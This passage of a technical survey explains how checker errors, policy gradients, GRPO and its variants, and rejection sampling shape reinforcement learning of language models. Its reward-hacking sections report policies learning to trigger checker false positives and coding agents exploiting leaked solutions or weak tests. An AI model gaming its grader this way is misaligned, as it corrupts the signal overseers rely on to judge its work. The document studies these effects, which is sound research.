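Checker errors also add noise to each update, which averages leave out. If the model always solves a prompt, a perfect checker gives every completion the same grade, so the prompt has no effect on training. But if the checker rejects that prompt's right completions at a rate *b* of 0.14, all 16 completions in a group pass only 9% of the time (0.86^16), so 91% of the groups look mixed. For a prompt that the model never solves, a false-positive rate of 0.02 makes 28% of groups look mixed. The updates from these groups cancel out over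 time, but each one pushes the model in a random direction. A filter that keeps only mixed groups, like the one in *DAPO*, would keep them all.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether such noise changes only how fast a model learns or also the final result. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper's theory predicts slower learning when 1 − *a* − *b* is positive, no progress when it is zero and collapse when it is negative. They report that its experiments on code agree, although false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same value of 1 − *a* − *b*. Experiments with deliberately corrupted grades mostly support the theory, but some models lose more accuracy than the formula implies.

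Cai and colleagues prove that if a developer knows the rate *a* at which the checker accepts wrong answers and the rate *b* at which it rejects correct ones, subtracting *a* from the grade and dividing by 1 − *a* − *b* restores the true grade on average. The division also magnifies noise when 1 − *a* − *b* is small, so they propose another correction that reweights the updates and needs only *b*. They estimate *b* during training by having a small language model recheck a sample of rejected completions. Gupta and Joshi put the gain from correction at 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

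### Errors that the policy can learn to produce

The derivation fails when errors depend on the text. Write *c*(*y*) for the true correctness of a completion *y*, 1 or 0, and let both error rates vary with *y*:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{grade}] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,c(y)\,(1-b(y)) + (1-c(y))\,a(y)\,\big]$$

No constant can be factored out of this average. Training can still raise it by making correct completions more likely, but also by shifting wrong completions towards texts that the checker tends to accept, without increasing the pass rate.

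Suppose one wrong completion in a hundred has a feature that always makes the checker accept it. Then *a* starts at 0.01, and the formula for random errors predicts almost no harm. But a completion with this feature gets the same grade of 1 as a correct one, so training makes the feature more common. If the model can produce the feature on any prompt, *a* can rise towards 1.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding known errors to a perfect checker for decimal arithmetic. They trained two models with four rollouts per problem and tracked true correctness throughout. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. The result was similar when the checker rejected right answers in one common layout, because the model learned to use another layout and then improved normally.

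False positives that depended on the completion's text did more damage. When the checker accepted answers close to the true value, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and learning stalled because almost every rollout received a 1. Two other checkers accepted any completion that contained a chosen word. When the word was a polite opener, the model added it and still reasoned mostly correctly. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model began to write code it couldn't run and then gave an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 64.3% with the polite word, 0.6% with the programming language and 85.6% with the perfect checker.

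The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and on how much more reward a completion received with the trigger than without it. A trigger that worked only half the time did not spread. In another comparison, accepting near misses on one side of the true value led to collapse, while accepting them on both sides led only to a plateau, even though it produced more errors.

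Huang and colleagues saw a similar mismatch with graders built for actual use. They let a small language model reconsider the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then fine-tuned a grading model, which judged a fixed set of completions more accurately. But during training the policy found patterns that this grader wrongly accepted, and the best accuracy was only 55.6%.

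### Reward hacking in the laboratories' own reports

In reward hacking, a policy earns high grades by exploiting a weakness in the grading without doing the intended task. Two 2026 reports by AI companies describe it in the companies' own training.

*IQuest-Q1* describes a standing risk that models that run commands and edit files will exploit leaked solutions or weaknesses in the tests. The company removes material that could reveal a solution before a task starts, restricts what the model can access while it works, and audits the finished rollouts with rules and a language-model judge. It keeps confirmed cases of exploitation out of the training data. The company wrote its blocking rules in response to behaviour it had observed.

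Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere let a model grade its own completions during training. The reward rose, but the IFEval score, which ordinary code calculates, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. Because the same parameters produced both the answers and the grades, training could raise the reward by making the model a more lenient grader. They reduced the problem by also training the model on labelled grading examples and penalizing it for approving everything. This case provides little evidence about fixed checkers, which do not change when the model is updated.

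### Why more passes raise the risk

Every rollout is another chance to exploit an error in the checker. Suppose each rollout on some prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a wrong completion that the checker accepts. With the 26 attempts per question reported for R1-Zero, the chance of at least one such completion is about 0.3%. With 1,000 passes over the prompt and 16 attempts per pass, it is about 80%, even if the policy doesn't change.

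Once the checker passes a wrong completion, training reinforces it. If it is the only one of 16 rollouts in the group to pass, its grade is 15/16 above the group's average, which is the largest lead possible. The update makes similar completions more likely, so the next pass over the prompt is more likely to produce one. The risk is greatest on prompts where no rollout is correct, because only the false positives are reinforced.

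How much of this risk comes from repetition depends on the error. If the checker has a weakness on every prompt, the policy can find it as easily in a long run on fresh prompts as in one on old prompts. Egashira and colleagues trained for only one epoch, and their policies still learned the planted errors. A flaw in a single prompt, such as a wrong reference answer, can do little harm in one visit. But if the reference for the primes question were 78, a thousand visits would repeatedly reward the model for counting 1 as a prime. In supervised fine-tuning, repetition also reinforces a mistake in a written solution, but training on the same text again doesn't uncover new mistakes.

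Xu and colleagues tracked false negatives over 12 epochs on 5,000 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt in each epoch. By the end, the checker had wrongly rejected at least one answer for 46.7% of the prompts with one model and 50.5% with another. Occasional errors thus affected about half of the training set after 96 attempts per prompt. These percentages are cumulative and can only rise, so they don't show that the checker became less accurate.

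Lambert is less worried. He explains that most developers do without a learned reward model in mathematics and code "because the models are robust to over-optimization in these domains". The measurements support him where a rule-based checker rarely accepts a wrong answer, since the policy cannot exploit the rejection of a correct one. Gupta and Joshi also cite a run on programming problems with incomplete tests, in which false positives inflated the training grade by about eight points. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed.

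His remark is harder to apply to other graders. In the same survey, a fixed checker for logic puzzles tested only part of what the task required, and from about step 250 the measured grade rose while true performance stalled. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checker errors in long tasks that use tools, where a policy has the most chances to interfere with its own grading.

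## From grades to updates: the reinforcement objective and the imitation loss

A checker returns one number for a whole completion, and training has to turn that number into a small change to each of the model's parameters. SFT computes these changes by differentiating its loss, which varies smoothly with the model's probabilities. A checker's grade jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful derivative. Reinforcement learning instead differentiates the probability of each completion and uses the grade only as a multiplier.

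### The policy gradient

For one prompt, the expected grade is a sum over every completion the policy could generate. Only the probabilities in that sum depend on the parameters, so its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can add up a term for every possible text. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π = ∇π/π, so each ∇π equals π∇log π, and the sum becomes an average over sampled completions:

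$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Software can estimate this average from a handful of rollouts. For each one, it calculates the parameter change that would make the completion more likely, then multiplies that change by the grade. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, trace the method to Williams's 1992 REINFORCE algorithm. They note that the updates look like supervised learning, except that the model being trained wrote the texts.

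The log-probability of a completion is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so one grade multiplies the gradient of every token. If a completion lists the eight primes correctly but makes a mistake in the last addition, the update applies the same multiplier to the correct list and the mistake. Training favors the list over the mistake only across many rollouts, because the list also appears in the completions that pass.

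### Why subtracting a baseline helps

Grades of 0 and 1 can push a completion up but never down. Developers therefore subtract a baseline *b* from every grade. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as *b* doesn't depend on the completion it is applied to:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

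The last step works because the probabilities of all completions always add up to 1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the same proof token by token. The policy gradient can therefore use the advantage *r* − *b* in place of the grade:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

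The baseline changes only the noise in the updates. On a prompt the model always solves, every grade is 1 and the pass rate cannot rise. Without a baseline, each update still pushes up whichever completions happened to be sampled. These pushes cancel out over many updates, but each one moves the model at random. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from each grade makes them all zero.

For other pass rates, assume that the gradients of right and wrong completions are about equally long. The average squared size of one rollout's contribution is then proportional to

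$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (p-b)^2$$

which is smallest when *b* equals the pass rate *p*. At a pass rate of 0.9, moving the baseline from 0 to 0.9 cuts this number from 0.9 to 0.09. At a pass rate of 0.1 the cut is only from 0.1 to 0.09, so the baseline matters most on prompts the model usually solves.

The pass rate is unknown, so the software uses the group's average grade instead. That average includes the rollout's own grade, which slightly violates the condition on *b*. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this is harmless. In a group of eight, the resulting advantage is exactly 7/8 of the advantage measured against the other seven rollouts, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference. The version that uses only the other rollouts is called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO).

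### GRPO's advantage for one group

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), its report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The established algorithm then, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the grade and uses that prediction as the baseline. GRPO doesn't need this network, which saves memory, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. The textbook adds that GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt, because each completion's advantage depends entirely on the other completions for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question and graded them with a learned reward model. GRPO was used with checkers only later.

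GRPO subtracts the group's mean grade and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight completions for the primes question end in the correct answer, 77. The mean grade is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct completion gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages of the two correct completions sum to +3.46 and those of the six wrong ones to −3.46, so the group's total is zero.

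Bay and Yearick prove a compact formula for the whole group's update. Write *k* for the number of right completions, and *s̄*₊ and *s̄*₋ for the average log-probability gradients of the right and the wrong ones. Then

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The update moves the policy towards the right completions and away from the wrong ones, and the standard deviation σ determines the size of the step. With eight completions, σ is 0.33 for one success, 0.43 for two, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 for four.

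### The probability ratio and clipping

These formulas assume that the current policy generated the rollouts. That was true of *DeepSeekMath*, which made one update per sampling round. Where rollouts are stale, GRPO corrects for the difference between the old policy and the current one, as PPO does, with a probability ratio:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

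If the current policy is twice as likely as the old one to write a certain completion, the old policy's samples contain it half as often as they should, and a ratio of 2 makes up the difference. Ratios far from 1 also make the estimate erratic. The objective therefore limits them, in the form that *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) sets out for standard GRPO:

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

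Here clip replaces a ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. If ε = 0.2 and a right completion has an advantage of 1.73, the expression stops growing once the ratio passes 1.2, and the completion contributes nothing more until the next round. For a wrong completion, the limit is a ratio of 0.8. If an update has moved a completion in the wrong direction, for example by making a right one less likely, the minimum is the unclipped term, so training can still correct the mistake. Liu and colleagues define the ratio separately for each token, so one token can reach its limit while the rest of the completion continues to contribute.

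On the first update of a round, every ratio is 1 and no clipping occurs, so the gradient of the expression is the advantage times the gradient of the log-probability, as in the policy gradient. Later updates in the round only approximate the policy gradient.

### The optional KL penalty

GRPO's original objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one training started from. The measure of drift is the KL divergence. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it at each token from the ratio *u* of the reference model's probability to the current policy's:

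$$u - \log u - 1, \qquad u = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}$$

The estimate is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. A token whose probability has doubled adds 0.19, and one whose probability has halved adds 0.31. *DeepSeekMath* multiplied the estimate by 0.04, so a doubling added a penalty of less than 0.01, compared with advantages of around 1.

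Liu and colleagues leave the penalty out. They argue that a learned reward model is accurate only on texts like those in its training data, so a policy trained against it should stay near them, but that a rule-based checker has no such limit. Leaving out the penalty also removes the need to store and run a copy of the reference model. The argument assumes that the checker is as reliable on unusual text as on ordinary text. This is plausible for comparing whole numbers, but it fails for checkers like those of Egashira and colleagues, which contained planted errors that the policy learned to trigger.

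### What Dr. GRPO removed

Standard GRPO also divides each completion's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong completions both have an advantage of −0.58, one with 200 tokens and the other with 2,000. Each token in the long completion then gets a tenth of the weight of a token in the short one, so a model can reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer. Among correct completions, the same division favours shorter ones.

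Liu and colleagues removed both divisions, by length and by standard deviation, and named the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with each version. With GRPO, completions kept getting longer after the gains in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers on the benchmarks, and accuracy was similar. These results suggest that the length division contributed to the growing length of R1-Zero's completions, which many readers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues also found the length division in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it.

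Dividing by the standard deviation affects how much each prompt counts. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that it multiplies the advantages by about three with one success in eight, and by up to ten with groups of 64 to 128. Removing the division therefore makes updates smaller and distributes them differently, so a developer who switches methods may need a new learning rate.

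If right and wrong completions differ equally in both groups, an evenly split group produces a larger update than one split seven to one, with or without GRPO's division by σ. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the step lengths are 0.5 and 0.33 with the division, and σ², or 0.25 and 0.11, without it. GRPO therefore reduces the even split's lead from a factor of 2.3 to 1.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, concludes that GRPO concentrates on prompts that are almost decided and nearly ignores contested ones, which is right about the multiplier but goes too far for the update as a whole.

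### The SFT gradient

The SFT loss from the first section gives this update for one written solution:

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{SFT}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The gradient of the imitation loss contains the same log-probability gradient as the policy gradient, but the text comes from the dataset, even if the model was unlikely to write it, and its weight is always 1. *DeepSeekMath* likewise describes each training method by the source of its texts and the coefficient on their gradients.

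SFT and RLVR treat wording differently. Suppose the written solution says "Adding them", but the policy is more likely to write "Their sum is". SFT pushes the policy towards "Adding them" on every pass. In RLVR, the weight of either phrase depends on the final answer. If both phrases lead to 77 equally often, the pushes for and against each phrase cancel on average.

### Training on one's own successes

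Between the two methods lies SFT on the model's own right completions. STaR works this way, and so does rejection sampling fine-tuning, which usually draws several completions per prompt. The weight is 1 for a right completion and 0 for a wrong one. These are the grades themselves, so the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = \nabla_\theta\, p$$

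This is the policy gradient without a baseline. The two match exactly if the current policy generates the completions by ordinary sampling, and the software makes one update before sampling again and divides by the number of attempts. Zelikman and colleagues call STaR an approximation to this objective because it takes the most likely token at each position instead of sampling, and makes several updates on the same completions.

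| Method | Who writes the text | Weight if right | Weight if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A person or another model | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, one collection | The starting model | 1 | 0 |
| Rejection sampling, repeated | The current policy | 1 | 0 |
| Policy gradient with baseline *p* | The current policy | 1 − *p* | −*p* |
| GRPO | The current policy | (1 − *p*)/σ | −*p*/σ |

Rejection sampling discards the failures, which makes the update less precise but doesn't change its average direction. The log-probability gradients of all completions average to zero, so moving towards the successes is on average the same as moving away from the failures. In one group of eight, though, the six failures may include two that count 1 as a prime. GRPO makes those two completions less likely directly, while rejection sampling does so only indirectly, by giving more probability to the successes.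 Rejection sampling also has no baseline, which makes its updates noisier, most of all on prompts the model already solves.

*DeepSeekMath* compared these methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Early in training, rejection sampling from the current policy performed about as well as rejection sampling from the starting model. It did clearly better later, when the two models differed more. GRPO outperformed both, but this doesn't show how much learning from failed attempts helped, because GRPO also used scores from a reward model, while rejection sampling used only whether each answer was correct.

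Neither method learns anything from a prompt on which every attempt fails. Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR stopped solving new problems for this reason. Their remedy, rationalization, gives the model the correct answer as a hint, has it write reasoning that leads to that answer, and trains it on the reasoning as though there had been no hint. Accuracy rose especially quickly with rationalization in their experiments on adding numbers of up to five digits. The added texts are closer to SFT data than to rollouts because the policy wrote them in response to a different prompt.

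### Three objectives, one pass rate

The number by which rejection sampling divides turns out to matter. If the software averages over only the right completions for each prompt, it estimates

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\;\big|\;y \text{ is right}\,\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p} = \nabla_\theta \log p$$

The objective is now the logarithm of the pass rate. Raising it is maximum likelihood for the event "the answer is right", much as SFT is maximum likelihood for one particular text. With a fixed number of attempts the match is only approximate, because the software skips groups that contain no correct answer.

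GRPO has an objective of this kind too. Davis and Recht derive it by assuming a group so large that its mean and standard deviation equal the true values, *p* and √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The derivation takes two lines:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1-p}}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

$$\nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

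The fraction in the last expression is GRPO's advantage. Bay and Yearick credit the same result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues as well.

All three objectives increase with *p*, so on a single prompt they favour the same updates. With several prompts, they can favour different ones. Suppose one update would raise the pass rate on a hard prompt from 0.10 to 0.11, and another would raise it on a medium prompt from 0.50 to 0.53. The plain policy gradient favours the second, which gains three percentage points instead of one. Maximum likelihood multiplies each gain by 1/*p*, giving 0.10 and 0.06, so it favours the first. GRPO multiplies the gains by 3.3 and 2, giving about 0.03 and 0.06, so it favours the second.

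The size of the update depends both on the weight on a point of pass rate and on how easily the pass rate moves, and pass rates near 0 or 1 are usually hard to move. In the simplest model, where a single parameter controls the pass rate through a logistic curve, ∇*p* equals *p*(1 − *p*). The right half of the table shows each weight multiplied by that factor.

| Pass rate | Weight: plain | Weight: GRPO | Weight: log *p* | Update: plain | Update: GRPO | Update: log *p* |
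|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

In this model, the plain policy gradient and GRPO both make their largest updates on prompts of medium difficulty, but GRPO makes relatively larger updates on the easiest and hardest prompts. Maximum likelihood makes its largest updates on the hardest prompts.

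Groups of ordinary size weaken GRPO's emphasis on very easy and very hard problems, because most groups on those problems are all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick calculate that eight rollouts give 93% of the large-group gradient at a pass rate of 0.5 but only 54% at 0.05, where reaching 95% would take 69 rollouts. They also applied the formulas to 215,608 mathematics problems with known pass rates for an 8-billion-parameter model. In the large-group limit, problems with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 receive 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% without the division. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

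The simulation suggests that even this modest shift can matter. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had an average pass rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with the version without the division. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one had no effect on the others, whereas in a language model it can help or harm them. GRPO also takes longer steps at the same learning rate, which may account for part of the gap.

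Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to *p* itself. A model flexible enough to solve every prompt would reach the same optimum with all of them. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task. They allow that the objective may affect the course of training, and actual runs stop long before every pass rate reaches 1.

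### Between reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a family of objectives, MaxRL, that runs from the plain policy gradient to maximum likelihood. It starts from the series for the logarithm, whose gradient is a sum over pass@*k*:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k$$

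The first term alone is the plain policy gradient, which raises pass@1. Each further term adds credit for solving the prompt at least once in more attempts, which distinguishes a prompt the model rarely solves from one it never solves. The paper proves that averaging over the correct completions in a group of *N* gives, on average, exactly the first *N* terms. Extra rollouts therefore bring the objective closer to log *p*, whereas with the plain policy gradient they only reduce noise. At a pass rate of 0.01 and with 16 rollouts, the weight on the prompt is about 15, compared with about 3.7 for GRPO.

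MaxRL changes one line of GRPO's code, dividing by the group's mean grade instead of its standard deviation. For the group with two successes in eight, the advantages for a success and a failure are +3 and −1 under MaxRL, +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO, and +0.75 and −0.25 under Dr. GRPO. In all three, a success's advantage is three times the size of a failure's, so the methods differ only in how much weight they give this group relative to others.

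The first experiment in the paper used image classification, where exact maximum likelihood is possible. When pass rates started low, the plain policy gradient made hardly any progress, while MaxRL came close to exact maximum likelihood once it had enough rollouts. The second experiment trained a small model on a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze outperformed RLOO with 128, and with 16 it outperformed GRPO with 128. The language model experiments used two models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics prompts. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1 in all four tests, and its pass@*k* was higher than that of both GRPO and the starting model in seven of eight comparisons. The advantage was smaller than in the mazes, and these models are small by current standards.

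Weighting rare successes more heavily makes updates noisier. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, analyses this effect with a weight of *p*^−γ. Setting γ to 0 gives the plain policy gradient, 1 gives maximum likelihood, and larger values favour hard prompts even more. The true value of *p* is unknown during training, so the weight has to be estimated from the number of successes in the group. With one success in eight, the multiplier on the successful completion's gradient, before any baseline, is 1/8 at γ = 0, 1 at γ = 1 and 4.5 at γ = 2. At high γ a single lucky rollout can therefore dominate an update, and the noise grows with the square of the multiplier.

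Zheng also argues that a fair comparison must give every objective the same step length, since a larger gain might otherwise come from a larger step. The best γ then depends on the measure of success, how easily each prompt's pass rate moves, and the noise. For the average pass rate and a single small step without noise, the formula gives γ = 0 as the best value, because the plain policy gradient is by definition the direction in which that average rises fastest. MaxRL's better pass@1 scores must therefore come from training over many steps. One likely reason is that once the model starts to solve hard prompts, they produce mixed groups in later steps. The paper reports that MaxRL found at least one right completion for more of the training prompts than GRPO did.

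## Why a prompt can be used again: the argument premise by premise

The update rules describe a single training step, while Lambert makes a claim about hundreds of passes over the same prompts. His chapter justifies them by the time a model needs to learn new behaviours. That explains why a developer would want many passes, but not why they should do less harm than in SFT. The two update rules supply an argument for this, with three premises:

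1. Each visit to a prompt brings new completions from the current policy.
2. Any mix of right completions satisfies the RL objective, but only the written text satisfies SFT.
3. The RL update fades once the policy solves a prompt, but the SFT loss keeps pushing until the model has memorized the text.

### What a second pass repeats

RLVR normally reuses only the prompt and samples new completions each time. With 16 rollouts per prompt per epoch, a hundred epochs give the model 1,600 completions to learn from for each prompt, most of them different. SFT reuses the written answer too, so the model trains on the same text a hundred times.

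A developer can also reduce generation by making several updates with the same rollouts. The model then trains on the same texts again, token for token, as in SFT, except that failures carry negative weights. Clipping limits how far this reuse can shift a completion's probability. Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, note that their theorems about what such methods optimize don't cover several updates on one batch. Their method lets developers adjust how sharply it weights the best rollouts. When sharp weighting makes training unstable, they suggest fewer updates per batch as one remedy.

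Training can reuse old grades without reusing the old texts. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, stored the latest rollouts for each question and used the stored grades only to calculate the advantages of new rollouts. One new rollout with seven stored ones gave about the same accuracy as eight new ones, for three small models on both GSM8K and MATH. This method depends on repeating questions, because a new question has no stored rollouts.

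Lambert compares fresh rollouts with a repeated written answer, so the three premises concern those two.

### Premise 1: each visit brings new completions

New rollouts reflect what the policy has learned since the prompt was last used. If the policy has stopped counting 1 as a prime, the next group of rollouts for the primes question contains the mistakes that remain, and the update addresses those.

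Long completions almost never recur word for word. If every token of a 2,000-token completion has a probability of 0.95, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵. But the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are, can fall during training. If the probability of each token rises to 0.999, the same text has a probability of 14%. A group of 16 completions then contains about two copies of it on average, and another pass over the prompt yields much less new data.

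GRPO can contribute to this narrowing. In a toy task with a very small network, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO reinforced already likely solutions more than rare ones. Over 200 steps, pass@*k* improved at the training difficulty for every *k* tested up to 32, but pass@32 fell on harder versions of the task.

Completions can be worded differently and still have the same content. Eight completions that add the primes in the same order and differ only slightly in phrasing may teach the model little more than one would. Each grade also carries at most one bit of information.

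### Premise 2: any mix of right completions will do

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every policy that produces only correct completions maximizes the RL objective, since a pass rate cannot exceed 1.

If a policy writes two correct completions, A and B, with probability 0.5 each, RL has nothing left to change. SFT on A still raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, even though B is correct. To see what happens before RL reaches that point, we can start with a policy that also writes a wrong completion, C. The probabilities are 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.7 for C, so the pass rate *p* is 0.3.

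Each completion *i* has a logit *z*ᵢ, a score that the policy converts into a probability π*ᵢ* by exponentiating it and dividing by the total. The gradients on the logits are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - p), \qquad \frac{\partial \log \pi_A}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} 1 - \pi_A & \text{for } i = A \\ -\pi_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a learning rate of 1, the first RL update adds 0.2 × 0.7 = +0.14 to A's logit, 0.1 × 0.7 = +0.07 to B's and 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.21 to C's. The first update for SFT on A adds +0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. The software then recalculates the probabilities and repeats. The second update is +0.16, +0.07 and −0.23 for RL, and +0.50, −0.10 and −0.39 for SFT. The table shows the probabilities, in per cent, over a thousand updates.

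| Updates | RL: A | RL: B | RL: C | SFT: A | SFT: B | SFT: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| 1 | 25.4 | 11.9 | 62.7 | 50.4 | 10.2 | 39.4 |
| 2 | 32.3 | 13.8 | 53.8 | 69.8 | 7.8 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 55.8 | 17.4 | 26.8 | 87.1 | 4.1 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 74.8 | 15.3 | 9.9 | 93.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 94.0 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 99.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 98.2 | 1.8 | 0.05 | 99.9 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

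SFT removes B almost as thoroughly as C. Its gradient doesn't depend on the grades, so it lowers the probability of a right answer other than A in the same way as that of a wrong one. SFT also learns faster than RL, reaching a pass rate of 91% after five updates, compared with 73% for RL.

RL raises B's logit in every update, and B's probability climbs from 10% to 17% while C shrinks. B's probability then falls because A's logit rises faster. A starts out twice as likely as B, and is about 5 times as likely after ten updates, 17 times after a hundred and 56 times after a thousand. RL therefore keeps B available for much longer than SFT does, but doesn't prevent its decline. The difference remains at similar pass rates. When both methods pass about 90% of the time, B has a probability of 15% under RL and 4% under SFT.

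### Why A pulls ahead

Each right completion's gradient is proportional to its own probability, so A's logit gains twice as much as B's in the first update. In general, the gap between the two logits grows by (1 − *p*)(π*_A* − π*_B*) per update. Lochab and colleagues derive a similar formula for GRPO and conclude that the gap widens at an accelerating rate. But they treat the advantage of a right completion as constant, whereas in the example it is 1 − *p*, which shrinks as the policy improves. The gap grows by 0.07 in the first update, 0.11 in the fifth and 0.065 in the tenth, so its growth accelerates early on and then slows, though it never stops.

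GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies all three gradients by the same number, so the policy passes through nearly the same mixtures in fewer updates. With this division and very large groups, A reaches 94% after about 16 updates, compared with a hundred for plain RL and 11 for SFT. The normalization and the learning rate therefore strongly affect how much more slowly RL settles on one completion than SFT does.

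These figures use exact averages, whereas actual training samples a few rollouts at a time. Lochab and colleagues tested training with sampled rollouts on a policy over 20 outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in all five runs of 300 steps. When they started equal, one still came to dominate in every run, but which one varied. Exact gradients would have kept them equal, so sampling chance determined which one dominated. Once an output becomes rare, it seldom appears in a group and is unlikely to recover. Lochab and colleagues call the collapse irreversible, which is slightly too strong, since a rare output can still be sampled.

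Much of this chance comes from reinforcing the successes. If a group contains three copies of A and none of B, reinforcing A lowers B's probability. Penalizing C raises A and B in proportion to their current probabilities, regardless of which of them the group contains. This may help explain a result by Zhu and colleagues, cited in *CoRPO* (2025), that penalizing only wrong completions improved pass@*k* across the whole range of *k*, while reinforcing only right ones reduced diversity.

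Wording that doesn't affect the answer behaves differently from A and B, because only sampling noise shifts it. The steady drift towards A appears when right completions compete directly with wrong ones, as different approaches to a problem may. Lochab and colleagues therefore let each item in their theory represent all solutions that use the same reasoning strategy. So RL can narrow the range of strategies while the exact wording still varies fairly freely.

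### Several written answers per prompt

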